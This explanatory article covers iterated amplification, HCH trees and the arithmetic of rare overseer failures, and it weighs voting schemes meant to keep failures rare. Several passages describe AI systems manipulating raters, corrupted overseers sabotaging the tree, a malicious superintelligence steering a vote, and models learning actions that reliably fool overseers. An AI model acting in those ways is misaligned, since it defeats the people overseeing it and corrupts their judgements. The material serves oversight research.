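# Rare human failures in very large amplification trees

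## How an amplification tree works and how an overseer can fail

Iterated amplification is a proposed method for training AI systems on tasks that no single person could do or check. A person splits a hard question into easier ones, gives each to a copy or imitation of themselves, and combines the answers. The copies may split their questions too, so one question can grow into a tree of millions or billions of small ones. Paul Christiano developed the idea and was at OpenAI when the main paper on the method appeared in 2018.

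In effect, the same person is consulted at every point of this tree. People sometimes slip or misread, and some questions or arguments might mislead or unsettle even a careful person. In a tree of a billion consultations, a failure too rare to happen in one working life could happen many times. Researchers disagree about how much that matters.

### Tasks beyond human scale

Training a machine learning system requires a training signal, which is a measure of how well the system is doing. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by where that signal can come from. A program can score a game of Go, and a person can label a photograph or judge whether a car is being driven well. Neither method works for designing a transit system, setting economic policy or running the security of a large computer network, because these tasks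 involve too much for one person to take in and their real results may take years to arrive. The paper calls such tasks "beyond human scale".

The usual workaround is to train on something easier to measure, such as users' reported satisfaction. Christiano and colleagues warned that a system trained hard to get high ratings may learn to keep up false appearances or to manipulate the people rating it. According to *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), human feedback becomes unreliable once models begin to surpass their supervisors, and it can then reward behaviour that only looks correct.

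Amplification requires that people can break a large task into smaller ones and can do the smallest ones unaided. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) illustrates both abilities with the task of securing a computer network. Someone who cannot secure the whole network can still divide the problem into attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and the ways those attacks might interact. The same person can also judge whether one line in a log file looks suspicious. If people have both abilities, amplification can combine their judgements on small tasks into a training signal for the large one.

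### From a split question to a trained model

Christiano and colleagues write H for the human, X for the model in training, and Amplify^H(X) for the two working together. To answer a question Q, H asks X a subquestion that would help, X answers it, and H asks another. After a fixed number of rounds, H writes the final answer.

One worked example is a choice between two designs for a city's transit system. H might ask which design is more useful, which costs more, and what could go wrong with each. H might then split the question of usefulness into the needs of particular groups of riders, the likely traffic and the expected delays, and split the traffic forecast into present ridership and capacity at the bottlenecks. Combining the answers takes value judgements as well as facts, because someone has to decide which risks are acceptable and how to weigh one benefit against another. There is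 no answer key, so the method defines a good answer only by how H splits questions and combines answers.

Next, X learns to predict the final answer directly, without splitting the question. At first X's answers are noise, so H ignores them and X learns only what H can answer alone. H can then use X's simple answers to answer slightly harder questions, X learns to answer these too, and the cycle repeats. Because human time is expensive, a second model learns to imitate H's part of the work and generates most of the training examples.

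Ajeya Cotra's guest post *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* separates the two halves of the cycle. In amplification, the slow half, a person uses many calls to the model to do better than either could alone. Distillation trains a fast model to reproduce what the slow system did. Cotra compares the cycle to AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program that used a neural network's quick guesses to guide a long search through possible moves, then trained the network to predict the result of the search. The comparison is limited because the rules of Go determine who has won.

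*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) uses the term "imitative amplification" for distillation in which the model copies the amplified human's answers. Christiano and colleagues expected many important applications to instead use the amplified human to define a reward that the model would learn to maximise.

Their own experiments involved no people. A short hand-written program did the splitting for five puzzles, including finding the shortest path through a network of 64 points. The model learned almost as fast as one trained on the correct answers. Depending on the puzzle, it needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the splitting program, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of worked examples. This is decent evidence that the training cycle is stable when the splitting is flawless, but the experiments didn't test what happens when an overseer gets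 tired or falls for a bad argument.

In October 2025, *Human-AI Complementarity* still listed iterated amplification among the techniques that nobody had evaluated on realistic tasks. Researchers have since tested the splitting step by itself. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* describes a 2026 experiment in which delegating subtasks helped with factual questions and reading comprehension but failed completely at detecting deception. The subquestions drew out what a conversation was about but lost the original question of whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously.

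### HCH and the example tree

Arguments about amplification usually concern an idealised version called HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". In HCH, a person, Hugh, has a machine that answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he had the same machine. Hugh can therefore consult a perfect copy of himself, who can consult another, and so on without end. In this basic form, the copies exchange only questions and answers, up and down the tree. Christiano later favoured a stronger variant in which the copies can also talk to one another directly and share a memory.

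Nobody could run HCH, because its recursion never ends and no model imitates a person perfectly. The idealisation is useful because it divides one hard problem into two: whether a tree of perfect copies would give good and safe answers, and whether a trained model would come close enough to that tree. The worry about rare human failures already arises in the first problem, which assumes perfect imitation.

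In practice engineers never build the whole tree either. Each round of training performs one level of splitting, and the current model stands in for everything below it. Christiano and colleagues hope that the finished model will approximate the behaviour of an exponentially large team of copies of H, though it may reach its answers by quite different means. Trained imitations thus replace the copies. They make errors because their training is imperfect, and they also inherit the person's weaknesses. An argument that would fool the person will also fool a faithful imitation, and making the imitation more accurate does not help. The word "overseer" refers to whichever of the two, person or imitation, answers at a given node.

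One tree will serve as the example throughout. Every overseer above the bottom level asks ten subquestions, so the branching factor b is 10. The top question, or root, is at depth 0 and there are nine levels below it, so the depth d is 9. Each level has ten times as many consultations as the one above:

N = 1 + 10 + 10² + … + 10⁹ = (10¹⁰ − 1) / 9 = 1,111,111,111

That is about 1.11 billion consultations. A billion of them are leaves, where the overseer answers without asking further questions, and one more level would multiply the total by about ten. If each consultation took a person fifteen minutes, the whole tree would take about 278 million hours, or 139,000 years of full-time work. The values of b and d are illustrative, since the proposal does not fix either.

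### Lapses and bad inputs

Here, an overseer fails when a consultation goes wrong through the overseer's own fault. An overseer who reasons sensibly from a wrong answer supplied from lower in the tree has not failed, even if the result is wrong.

An online experiment with arithmetic puzzles illustrates two very different ways to fail. Raoelison and De Neys (2019), in *Do we de-bias ourselves?*, gave 62 people 50 versions of a well-known trick question. In one version, a building has 340 dogs and cats in total, and 300 more dogs than cats. How many cats are there? Most people think of 40, but the right answer is 20. Participants first gave a quick hunch, then had as long as they liked to reconsider, but they got no feedback. Of the 62, 38 gave mostly wrong final answers from the first problem to the last.

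Raoelison and De Neys mixed these with 50 control questions that differed by a few words. In one, a building has 340 dogs and cats, 300 of them are dogs, and the number of cats really is 40. For the control questions, 99% of final answers were right. Raoelison and De Neys did not investigate the remaining 1%, but a misreading or a stray click seems the natural explanation, and someone who made such a slip would probably get the same question right on a second try.

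A slip of that kind is a lapse, a failure that happens by chance and would probably not recur. The trick question is a bad input, one on which the same person fails nearly every time, only for the 38 people who stayed wrong. Another 14 participants gave a correct final answer from the first trial and mostly kept doing so, and 10 were wrong at first but worked out the trick before the twentieth trial. Their improvement would be less reassuring in an amplification tree, because a fresh copy of the person does not remember what an earlier copy worked out.

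The notation for this distinction comes from software engineering. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, a NASA report, asked what happens when several programmers independently write a program to the same specification. For each input x they defined θ(x) as the proportion of programmers whose program would give a wrong output on x. Carried over to amplification, the crowd of programmers becomes a crowd of repeated consultations with one overseer, and θ(x) is the chance that the overseer fails when asked question x. Averaging over the questions gives the overall failure rate:

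p = Σ q(x) θ(x)

where q(x) is the share of all consultations in which the question is x. A lapse is what happens when θ(x) is small but not zero and luck runs out. A bad input has θ(x) close to 1. Plenty of questions will fall in between, so the difference is one of degree. The element of chance comes from whatever varies between consultations, such as a person's attention that day or the randomness in a model's output. If nothing varied at all, θ(x) would be exactly 0 or 1 for every question and there would be no lapses.

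Because p is an average, it depends on the questions as well as on the overseer. A person who gets 1% of the control questions and all of the trick questions wrong has a p of about 50% on an even mix of the two. If only one question in a thousand is a trick question, p falls to about 1.1%, although the person is no better at arithmetic. Amplification depends on the overseer's p for the questions that arise in the tree.

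An average failure rate also doesn't show how failures are distributed across questions. Suppose Anna has a one-in-a-million chance of error on every question, while Ben is always wrong on one question in a million and always right on the rest. Both have p = 0.000001. Asking Anna again will almost certainly correct her mistake, but Ben will give the same wrong answer every time, so a majority vote among copies of him won't correct it.

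Psychologists draw a related distinction, but about different people rather than copies of one person. In *Enriching Psychological Research by Exploring the Source and Nature of Noise*, Sundh, Millroth and colleagues (2025) contrast two patterns in people's answers to the same task. Answers vary independently between people in the Thurstonian pattern, but are linked in the Brunswikian pattern because people who have adapted to the same surroundings have learned to rely on similar cues. Each pattern predicts a different relationship between confidence, difficulty and response time, so experimenters can tell them apart.

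### Wrong answers and changed motives

Everyone in the puzzle experiment who said 40 was presumably trying to get the right answer. An overseer can also fail by no longer trying to help.

Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, makes this distinction for AI systems by comparing them to a human assistant. The assistant buys apples because they believe their employer likes them, but the employer prefers oranges. Christiano considers this assistant aligned because they are trying to do what the employer wants and are only mistaken about what that is. More knowledge would make the assistant more useful but no more aligned. He concedes that the definition is imprecise and that it is unclear what words like "motive" and "intention" mean for an AI system.

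*Universality and Security Amplification* applies the same concern with motives to the copies inside the tree. Christiano wants each copy to be corrigible, which for a system that communicates by text means being honest, volunteering useful information and following the instructions of the person it serves. He imagines two ways a copy of himself might stop being corrigible. On one day in a million he might feel an irresistible urge to watch the world burn, or a clever argument might convince him that he ought to sabotage the whole collaboration. The urge is a lapse that is unlikely to strike many copies at once, whereas the argument is a bad input that would turn every copy shown it into a saboteur. Christiano calls a sequence of messages with this effect an "attack", even when there is no attacker.

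Lapses and bad inputs can therefore each produce either a wrong answer or a changed motive, and a changed motive is more worrying. A mistaken overseer still wants the tree to succeed and would welcome a correction, but one who has turned against the task may hide it and may choose an answer because it will do harm further up the tree. The two failures may also occur at different rates. A person who gets one sum in a hundred wrong does not deliberately deceive their employer that often, so an estimate of p has to specify which failure it counts.

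## The case that a large tree will almost certainly meet a bad input

The argument from scale rests on four premises:

1. Some questions or messages would mislead even a careful overseer, or turn the overseer against the task.
2. Each consultation in the tree has some chance, however small, of containing one.
3. A tree that can do superhuman work needs an enormous number of consultations, and each further level multiplies that number by the branching factor.
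4. The consultations are separate enough for their small risks to add up.

If all four hold, a large enough tree will almost certainly contain at least one failure. A more careful overseer lowers the risk per consultation, but a bigger tree can cancel the improvement. This is why people who would trust the same overseer with any single question can still worry about a large tree.

### The arithmetic

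Suppose each consultation fails with probability p, independently of the others. One consultation goes well with probability 1 − p, two in a row with probability (1 − p)², and all N with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance that at least one fails is whatever remains:

P(at least one failure) = 1 − (1 − p)^N ≈ 1 − e^(−pN)

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small. The product pN is the expected number of failures. When pN is far below 1, the chance of at least one failure is roughly pN. When pN equals 1, the chance is about 63%, and when it equals 5, the chance is above 99%.

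For the example tree of 1.11 billion consultations, the formula gives:

| Failure rate p | Expected failures (pN) | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1,111 | practically 100% |
| 1 in 100 million | 11 | more than 99.99% |
| 1 in a billion | 1.1 | 67% |
| 1 in 10 billion | 0.11 | 10.5% |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.0011 | 0.11% |

A person who spends fifteen minutes on each consultation would complete about 320,000 of them in a forty-year career. If p is one in a billion, that person has roughly a one-in-3,000 chance of ever failing. The example tree contains as many consultations as about 3,500 such careers, so it will probably contain a failure. Keeping the chance of a failure in the tree to 1% would require an overseer who fails only about once in 110 billion consultations.

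The risk of a failure rises quickly as a tree gets deeper. With a branching factor of 10 and a failure rate of one in a million, a tree with five levels below the root has a 10.5% chance of containing a failure. With six levels the chance is 67%, and with seven it is more than 99.99%. The overseer must become ten times more reliable with each added level to keep the risk constant.

### From ten decisions to a billion

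Christiano raised the problem in 2016, using a much smaller group. He warned that naively combining agents can make the group less reliable than its members, even as it becomes more capable. *Iterated Amplification*, a textbook chapter from the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), gives an example in which a model misbehaves 1% of the time and one failure among ten decisions spoils the whole, so the combination fails 9.6% of the time. Christiano rounds this to 10%.

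He added that repeating the process could push the failure rate close to 1, even if it starts exponentially small. Under the same rule, with ten decisions in each round, a failure rate of 1% becomes 9.6% after one round, 63% after two and 99.996% after three. A rate of one in a billion takes longer to grow, reaching about 1% after seven rounds and 63% after nine, and failure is nearly certain after ten. Because training proceeds in rounds, a real project would face the problem in this form. The argument assumes that distillation copies the amplified system's failures along with its abilities.

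Christiano's 2016 model describes lapses in an agent that, with probability 1 − ε, follows a policy that behaves well on every input and, with probability ε, follows an adversarial one. The chance of drawing the adversarial policy doesn't depend on the question. He treated inputs that reliably cause failure as a separate problem. The same formula covers them if p stands for the share of consultations that contain a bad input, but the reasons for thinking p is above zero are then different. Anyone who has made a careless mistake has evidence of lapses. Even Christiano's imagined urge to watch the world burn, at one day in a million, would affect about 35 copies in the example tree if each handled 32 consultations a day. Nobody has a comparable figure for how often a consultation would contain an argument that turns a careful person into a saboteur.

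In 2018, the AI safety researcher William Saunders wrote that using more copies of the overseer raises the chance that one of them becomes corrupted, and that the corruption could easily spread to the rest. It might begin by chance, or an adversary might plant a corrupting message in the original question. Saunders was considering overseers who are allowed to read as much of an input as they have time for. He took Christiano's later proposals to imply that such overseers would probably go wrong after enough rounds of amplification, but he still saw a possible use for them on limited tasks and for a limited period. This is consistent with the arithmetic, since pN can stay well below 1 in a small enough tree.

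The formula is also optimistic in holding p fixed. A corrupted copy might write messages designed to corrupt others, which would raise p after the first failure.

### Evidence that bad inputs exist

David Udell, who studied the problem as a philosophy PhD student, argued in detail for the first premise. He argued that people have had limited time to think and have met only a narrow range of questions, while HCH would explore far more. He compared this to an image classifier that learns to find bone tumours in one hospital's X-rays and then fails at another hospital because the images there have a different tint. A person's habits of reasoning might fail in the same way on questions unlike any they have met before.

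Udell's first class of dangerous questions contains convincing ideological arguments. In the last century, political ideologies persuaded many people to abandon their earlier goals, join movements and armies, and recruit others. Udell takes this as proof that words can radically change some people's goals, whether or not the reasoning is sound. Most familiar examples are as long as a manifesto, and he thinks it is much harder to convert someone in 280 characters, though he does not rule it out. According to a reply to Udell, a short message only has to prompt the reader to ask a further question whose answer continues the conversion.

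Even so, Udell doubts that ideology would defeat the method. The designers can choose someone who is hard to sway, warn that person about arguments that target their values, and train the model only on how the person thinks when working seriously. The historical evidence is also indirect. Some people have been converted, but friends and grievances often contributed, so it is unclear how a chosen and forewarned researcher would respond to text alone.

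Udell worries more about credible threats. In his example, a researcher runs an automated theorem prover to check a formal model of the world. The program returns a valid proof that someone will simulate many copies of the researcher and torture them forever unless the researcher acts in a certain way. The researcher looks for a mistake in the proof and finds none. Even a level-headed person might give in, and a warning beforehand might not help. Because nobody has yet met a convincing argument of this sort, Udell infers that such arguments are rare among the ideas people have already explored. He suspects that they exist among unexplored ideas, and that automated searches could also find stranger inputs, perhaps even apparent nonsense that alters a reader's goals. Overall, he thinks the problem is real but that changes to the design can contain it.

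Supporters of amplification concede that this could happen. *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, says that a "weirdly compelling argument" might cause a group of well-meaning agents to "go insane" or work against their operator. Supporters and critics mostly disagree about how often this would happen and what the designers could do about it.

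### A small region of sensible behaviour

Wei Dai, a long-time writer on AI safety, suspects that bad inputs are closer to the norm than to rare exceptions. People may behave sensibly only in a small, hard-to-define region of possible inputs, and badly in much of the space around it. He draws an analogy with machine learning: trained systems often fail on inputs unlike their training data, and evolution shaped human judgement with no more foresight than engineers apply to a neural network.

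One of Dai's examples is a computer game in which seemingly sentient creatures have accidentally evolved. Is it acceptable to switch the game off? Does it matter if the player saves the game first but never intends to resume it? What if an identical copy is running on the same machine? Neither upbringing nor evolution has prepared people's moral instincts for these questions. Always leaving the game running isn't a safe default, because it could waste resources that might do more good elsewhere.

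A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley argued that the analogy between people and image classifiers is weaker than it seems. People can reason explicitly as well as react, and they can often notice when a situation is beyond their abilities. Explicit reasoning has also worked well in environments very different from those in which humans evolved, whereas image classifiers can fail on pictures that barely differ from their training data. Dai replied that some wrong arguments are extremely persuasive, and that intuition and reasoning cannot correct each other when both err in the same direction. He suggested that Nazism, conspiracy theories and cults may be cases of people exploiting these weaknesses in others.

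Some experimental evidence suggests that people and image classifiers share weaknesses, at least in vision. A tiny alteration to a photograph can make a classifier label a bear as a truck. *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes an experiment on whether such alterations also affect people. Subjects saw two images, neither showing a cat, and chose the one that seemed more like a cat. The alterations influenced their choices. This gives Dai's claim about values only slight support, because picking the more cat-like of two pictures is very different from abandoning one's goals.

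If Dai is right, the failure rate p depends mainly on how often the tree includes questions unfamiliar to the overseer. Suppose an overseer fails on one in a trillion familiar questions and one in ten unfamiliar ones. If one question in a million is unfamiliar, p is about one in ten million, and the expected number of failures in the example tree is 111. Nearly all of them come from the unfamiliar questions, so testing the overseer on familiar ones would reveal almost nothing about the risk.

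### From existence to a probability

Evidence that bad inputs exist doesn't show how often a tree would meet them. In the formula p = Σ q(x) θ(x), an input with θ(x) = 1 adds nothing to p unless the tree asks that question. There are about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible strings of 280 letters and spaces. Even if 10³⁰⁰ of them would corrupt the overseer, a billion strings drawn at random would almost certainly include none of them. A tree's questions come from a person's line of reasoning rather than random draws, so they might avoid the bad inputs entirely or lead straight to them. Udell's argument supports the claim that θ(x) is high for some x but includes no estimate of q(x).

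Some overseers might have a p of zero for certain kinds of failure. *Paul's research agenda FAQ* suggests that some people may have passed a threshold of rationality beyond which long reflection leads them only to correct conclusions, as long as nobody is trying to manipulate them. This is also speculative, and passing such a threshold would not protect anyone against threats or moments of inattention.

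Doubt about p also limits confidence in the conclusion. A researcher might be 99% sure that the example tree would never meet a bad input, but think that otherwise one consultation in a million would contain one. Their average estimate of p is then one in 100 million, and putting that into the formula gives a probability above 99.99% that the tree meets a bad input. Given the researcher's beliefs, the correct probability is about 1%, because the tree can meet a bad input only if the less likely hypothesis is true. A researcher can conclude that a tree will "almost certainly" meet a bad input only if they are almost certain that pN is well above 1.

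The formula also assumes that failures are independent. If they cluster, the expected number of failures is still pN, but the chance of at least one falls. Suppose each distinct question appears a thousand times in the tree, and the overseer fails on every bad input and on nothing else. The tree then has only about 1.1 million separate chances to contain a bad input. At a failure rate of one in a billion, the chance of any failure drops from 67% to 0.11%, but each bad question causes failures in a thousand consultations. At one in a million, the chance drops from near certainty to 67%. However the failures are related, the chance of at least one cannot exceed pN, so the low figure in the last row of the table holds without independence. The high figures depend on something close to independence.

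Another assumption is that the risk per consultation stays roughly constant as the tree grows. If the risks shrink fast enough, even an endless series of them need not add up to certainty. *Indefinite survival through backup copies* applies the same mathematics to a person who faces a fixed chance of dying in each period. That person will almost certainly die eventually, but if they could make copies with independent risks, the number of copies would only have to grow with the logarithm of time to give a non-zero chance of surviving forever.

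An amplification tree could benefit in a similar way if its questions became safer with depth. If the failure rate in the example fell twentyfold with each level while the number of consultations rose tenfold, each level would have half the expected failures of the level above. Even an infinitely deep tree would then have only twice the expected failures of its root alone. The argument from scale holds only if questions do not become safer that quickly.

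The formula gives the chance of a failure anywhere in the tree, even many levels below the final answer. At a constant rate of one in a million, about 1,000 of the 1,111 expected failures occur at the leaves and another 100 on the level just above them. The chance of a failure originating with the overseer at the root is still only one in a million. Christiano's 10% example assumes the worst case, in which any single failure ruins the result. But a poor estimate of ridership on one bus route might not change the choice between two transit systems.

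## The case that redundant overseers can keep failures rare

Computer engineers have long built reliable machines from parts that sometimes fail. One simple method is to run the same calculation three times and take the majority answer. If each run goes wrong with probability p, independently of the others, the majority is wrong only when at least two runs are, which happens with probability of about 3p². Tripling the computation therefore cuts an error rate of one in a million to about three in a trillion.

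In 2016 Christiano proposed protecting amplification trees in a similar way, by combining several overseers who usually behave well into a group that behaves well more often. He called this reliability amplification. He considered a step like this necessary if models learn by imitation, and thought that if it worked badly, cascading failures could be fatal to the plan of building a powerful, trustworthy system out of weaker ones.

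### Three overseers and a vote

For a single decision, the scheme has five steps:

1. Draw three overseers independently.
2. Let them talk for a while.
3. Have each propose an action, such as asking a particular subquestion or giving a final answer.
4. Have each approve as many of the three proposals as they like.
5. Carry out the proposal with the most approvals, choosing at random if there is a tie.

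As in Christiano's model of lapses, each overseer has a chance p of being bad, or actively harmful, and is otherwise good. With p at 1%, the possibilities are:

| Bad overseers | Chance | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.03% | Any of the proposals is acceptable |
| One | 2.94% | The result depends on whether the two good overseers can spot the bad proposal |
| Two or three | 0.03% | The bad overseers can outvote any good one |

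A group that ignored the votes and picked a proposal at random would fail 1% of the time, as often as one overseer working alone. Any improvement has to come from the case with one bad overseer.

Call the overseers A, B and C, and suppose that C is bad. If A and B approve each other's proposals and reject C's, their proposals get at least two approvals each and C's gets only one, so a good proposal wins. If everyone approves only their own proposal, all three tie and C's wins a third of the time, which is no better than picking at random. The worst case is when A and B approve everything and C approves only C's own proposal, which then wins by three approvals to two. A group this agreeable fails whenever any member is bad, which happens almost 3% of the time, so a single overseer would be safer.

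Language models have shown the same weakness. *Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) compared seven ways for three copies of a model to settle on an answer after a discussion. Only approval voting often failed to produce a decision. It failed in 59% of cases because the copies tended to approve every answer, so the answers kept tying. The copies were of Llama 3, a 2024 model that is weak by current standards, and none of them was trying to do harm. A careful person would presumably be choosier. Still, the scheme depends on overseers being willing to reject a colleague's proposal, and designers would have to test that willingness.

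### How much a vote can gain

If two good overseers always recognise a bad proposal, the group fails only when at least two of its three members are bad:

P(group fails) = 3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³

This is the best result three overseers can achieve, because two bad ones can always outvote the third. The improvement is large when p is small. At a failure rate of one in a million, replacing each overseer in the example tree with a group of three cuts the expected number of failures from 1,111 to about 0.003.

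Christiano thought a smaller gain more likely, since good overseers will sometimes disagree with each other or miss what is wrong with a bad proposal. Let w be the chance that the bad proposal wins when exactly one overseer is bad. For small p, the group's failure rate is then about

3wp + 3p²

The first term shrinks only in proportion to p, so it soon dominates as p falls. Suppose w is 1%, which would be impressive against a determined saboteur. At a p of one in a million, the group fails about 33 times less often than a single overseer, compared with about 333,000 times less often if recognition were perfect. The example tree would still have about 33 expected failures.

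Christiano hoped that repetition could increase any advantage over chance, however slight. One way to repeat the process is to replace each of the original three overseers with a group of three. If w stays at 1%, two layers and nine overseers cut the failure rate about a thousandfold. If w is 20%, the same reduction takes 14 layers and nearly five million overseers for every decision. So although a slight advantage is enough in theory, it is close to useless in practice, at least with this method.

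Repeating the judgement alone takes much less work. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) includes a proof that a selector who is only somewhat better than chance at comparing two proposals can become reliable through repeated comparisons. If one comparison favours the better proposal 60% of the time, the majority of 101 independent comparisons favours it about 98% of the time. The proof requires at least one useful proposal, because voting cannot select an answer that nobody has suggested. It also requires the selector to beat chance on every choice it faces. A clever piece of sabotage may look better than the honest alternative to most good overseers, in which case asking more overseers would make the wrong choice more likely.

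The conversation before the vote is also risky, because a bad overseer can influence the others. According to *L-MAD* (2026), a comparison of debate methods on legal questions, the effect depends on the participants' ability. Among models with about 8 billion parameters, voting on separately reasoned answers beat discussion aimed at consensus, since the models tended to adopt whichever line of reasoning came first or dominated, even when it was badly flawed. Among models with 30 billion parameters or more, consensus usually did better and worked like peer review. Kaesberg and colleagues also found that accuracy rose by about 3% when each copy wrote a full draft before seeing anyone else's. Christiano's scheme could easily do the same by having the overseers write their proposals before they talk.

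### Plans that must survive the loss of a member

An overseer in a tree decides which subquestion to ask, what to ask after hearing the answer, and when to stop. Holding a new vote at each of these steps can fail even when all three overseers begin well.

Suppose overseers A, B and C must decide which of two transit designs a city should build. A plans to compare them by cost per passenger, B by how many journeys each would shorten, and C by what could go wrong. All three plans are sensible, but each calls for a different first subquestion, and the group votes for A's. B and C now have an answer that fits A's plan rather than their own. The group in effect has A as its only overseer, because neither B nor C can carry on if A lapses at the next step.

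Christiano's remedy is to strengthen the requirement so that the group can form a shared plan that does the same job as any private plan one overseer could form. The others can then continue if any one overseer fails. He notes that it would also be enough for each pair to share a plan, provided the third overseer could settle disputes between them.

Writing the plan down is the natural way to share it. This should work well for a plan like A's, which fits into a sentence, but less well for one that rests on a hunch its owner cannot explain. Some of an expert's best decisions may rest on such hunches, so a group that acts only on plans all its members can follow may be more reliable than one expert but less capable.

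### Why overseers are harder to combine than computers

Redundant computing usually assumes that every working machine will produce the same right answer, but many questions in an amplification tree have a range of good answers. In Christiano's example, each overseer picks at random from 99 good answers and one bad one. Three overseers will give three different answers about 97% of the time, and the bad answer is as likely as any particular good one. If overseers with good answers cannot recognise one another's answers as good, no voting rule can bring the failure rate below 1%.

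A theorem in *Odds Law* (2026), a mathematical account of how systems become reliable by combining steps, generalizes this. The value of a check depends on the ratio of its chance of accepting a correct answer to its chance of accepting a wrong one. If the ratio is 1, the check carries no information, and stacking any number of such checks does not change the probability that the answer is correct.

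Voting can be very effective when there is a single right answer. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used language models to solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With twenty disks, the shortest solution takes just over a million moves. A system that got 1% of the moves wrong would fail, on average, after about a hundred moves.

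Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to a separate call to the model and sampled answers until one was ahead of every other by k votes. They threw out badly formatted answers, on the theory that a model that gets the format wrong has probably made a mistake in its reasoning too. The system finished the puzzle without a mistake, using fairly small models. If each vote has a 1% chance of being wrong and all the wrong votes go to the same answer, their formula gives a failure rate per move of about (1/99)^k. A lead of three votes would leave about one expected error in a million moves, and a lead of four about 0.01. A lead of six would be enough for a billion moves, so the required lead grows very slowly with the number of moves.

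This is the best available demonstration that redundancy can keep failures rare over a very large number of steps. However, Meyerson and colleagues state that it works only if, on every step, the model is likely to produce the right answer and no wrong answer is more likely. They also took the division into steps as given and counted two votes as agreeing only if they matched exactly. Much of the work in a tree fits these conditions less well. An overseer at the bottom who looks up a date has a similar task to a model moving a disk, but one who decides how to weigh delays against cost does not. CeSIA illustrates majority voting with three instances of a language model that diagnose the same patient. This case falls in between, because two instances can easily name the same disease but may write quite different treatment plans.

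Christiano also requires the overseers to have roughly balanced abilities. If a group contains two friendly humans, A and B, and one malicious superintelligence, C, then C will probably get its way whatever the voting rule. It can influence the result without persuading anyone, by casting the deciding vote between A's and B's proposals. If A and B each approve both, C can approve whichever is more likely to go wrong, and that one wins by three votes to two. A and B can counter this by favouring the better of their two proposals, but only if they can see the danger that C sees. A group of three has about a 3p chance of containing at least one bad member, so this opportunity arises about three times as often as a single overseer turns bad. Copies of one person are evenly matched, so this is less of a worry for an idealised tree than for a trained model that might fail in some unforeseen way.

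Overseers who confer also lose time to reading, criticising and defending proposals, whereas three computers can run side by side without slowing one another down. If each consultation lasts fifteen minutes and the discussion takes five, each overseer has a third less time for the question itself. Christiano was unsure whether anything could offset this loss. Longer discussion may not be useful in itself. When Kaesberg and colleagues varied the number of discussion rounds from one to ten on a set of reasoning questions, accuracy tended to fall slightly as the rounds increased, while adding participants tended to raise it.

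### Trading capability for reliability

Redundancy adds reliability at the cost of capability, the reverse of what splitting does. Alternating between the two helps only if the system comes out ahead overall, and Christiano wrote down a condition for this:

Δ′ / log R′ > Δ / log R

- R′ is the factor by which one round of splitting multiplies the failure rate, and Δ′ is the capability it adds.
- R is the factor by which one round of redundancy divides the failure rate, and Δ is the capability it costs.

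The logarithms appear because each round multiplies the failure rate but, in this simple picture, adds to or subtracts from capability. Undoing the increase in the failure rate from one round of splitting takes log R′ / log R rounds of redundancy, each of which lowers capability by Δ. Capability rises overall if the total loss is less than Δ′, which rearranges to the condition above.

Suppose, for illustration, that a round of splitting adds 5 units of capability and makes failures ten times as common, while a round of redundancy removes 4 units and makes failures a hundred times rarer. With logarithms to base 10, the left side of the condition is 5 and the right side is 2, so the condition holds. Two rounds of splitting and one of redundancy raise capability by 6 units and leave the failure rate unchanged. Now suppose that good overseers are poor at spotting sabotage, so that w is 20% and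 redundancy divides the failure rate by only 1.67. The right side rises to 18 and the condition fails. Offsetting the increase in failures from one round of splitting would take about four and a half rounds of redundancy, which would remove 18 units of capability, compared with the 5 that the splitting added.

With perfect recognition, the group's failure rate is about 3p², so R is about 1/(3p) and the condition becomes easier to meet as failures become rarer. R is 33 when p is 1% and 333,000 when p is one in a million. Suppose each round of splitting combines ten decisions, any of which can spoil the result. Starting from 1%, a vote cuts the failure rate to 0.03% and splitting raises it to 0.3%. The next vote cuts it to 0.003% and splitting raises it to 0.03%. The rate keeps falling from round to round as long as it starts below about 3%. Proofs about circuits with faulty parts have the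 same kind of threshold.

The vote has to come early, because after two rounds of splitting without one, the failure rate is already 63%, and a vote among three would raise it to about 70%. In Christiano's prototype code, the vote comes directly before the step that assembles the overseers into a tree.

Christiano called the condition "quite plausible but definitely not a sure thing". Nobody has measured the four quantities for people or for current models, and capability may not fit on one scale, since a change can make a system better at planning and worse at translation. He also pointed out that redundancy cannot lower the failure rate indefinitely, because the reliability of the human and of the training procedure limits how far it can fall. The group's vote cannot catch an error that enters afterward, when a model learns to imitate the group.

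### When the overseer only gives rewards

Some versions of the method could withstand occasional lapses without a vote. In reinforcement learning, the overseer rewards a model's actions, and the model learns to prefer those that earn a high reward. Christiano observed that if rewards run from 0 to 1 and the overseer fails 1% of the time, the failures shift the average reward for any action by at most 0.01. A disastrous action that deserves 0 might average 0.01, while a good one that deserves 0.9 would still average at least 0.89, so a model that maximises its average reward will still avoid the disaster. A model trained to imitate the overseer, by contrast, would learn to reproduce the 1% of failures.

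This protection does not help the model choose between actions whose proper rewards differ by less than about 0.01, and some serious harms might look that small to an overseer. It also assumes that the model has learned to maximise reward almost perfectly. Christiano accepted that real training may always leave some chance of a bad decision, which further rounds of splitting would multiply.

The figure of 0.01 also depends on the overseer's failures being lapses. If a particular action comes with an explanation that reliably fools the overseer, the reward for that action may shift by as much as 1. Reinforcement learning searches for actions that earn high rewards, so it could find such an action even if the overseer would almost never meet one by chance.

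### Inputs that defeat every copy

Voting has the same limitation. Christiano acknowledged that it cannot help against an input that defeats every copy. He intended reliability amplification to make lapses rarer, and left bad inputs to a separate proposal, security amplification.

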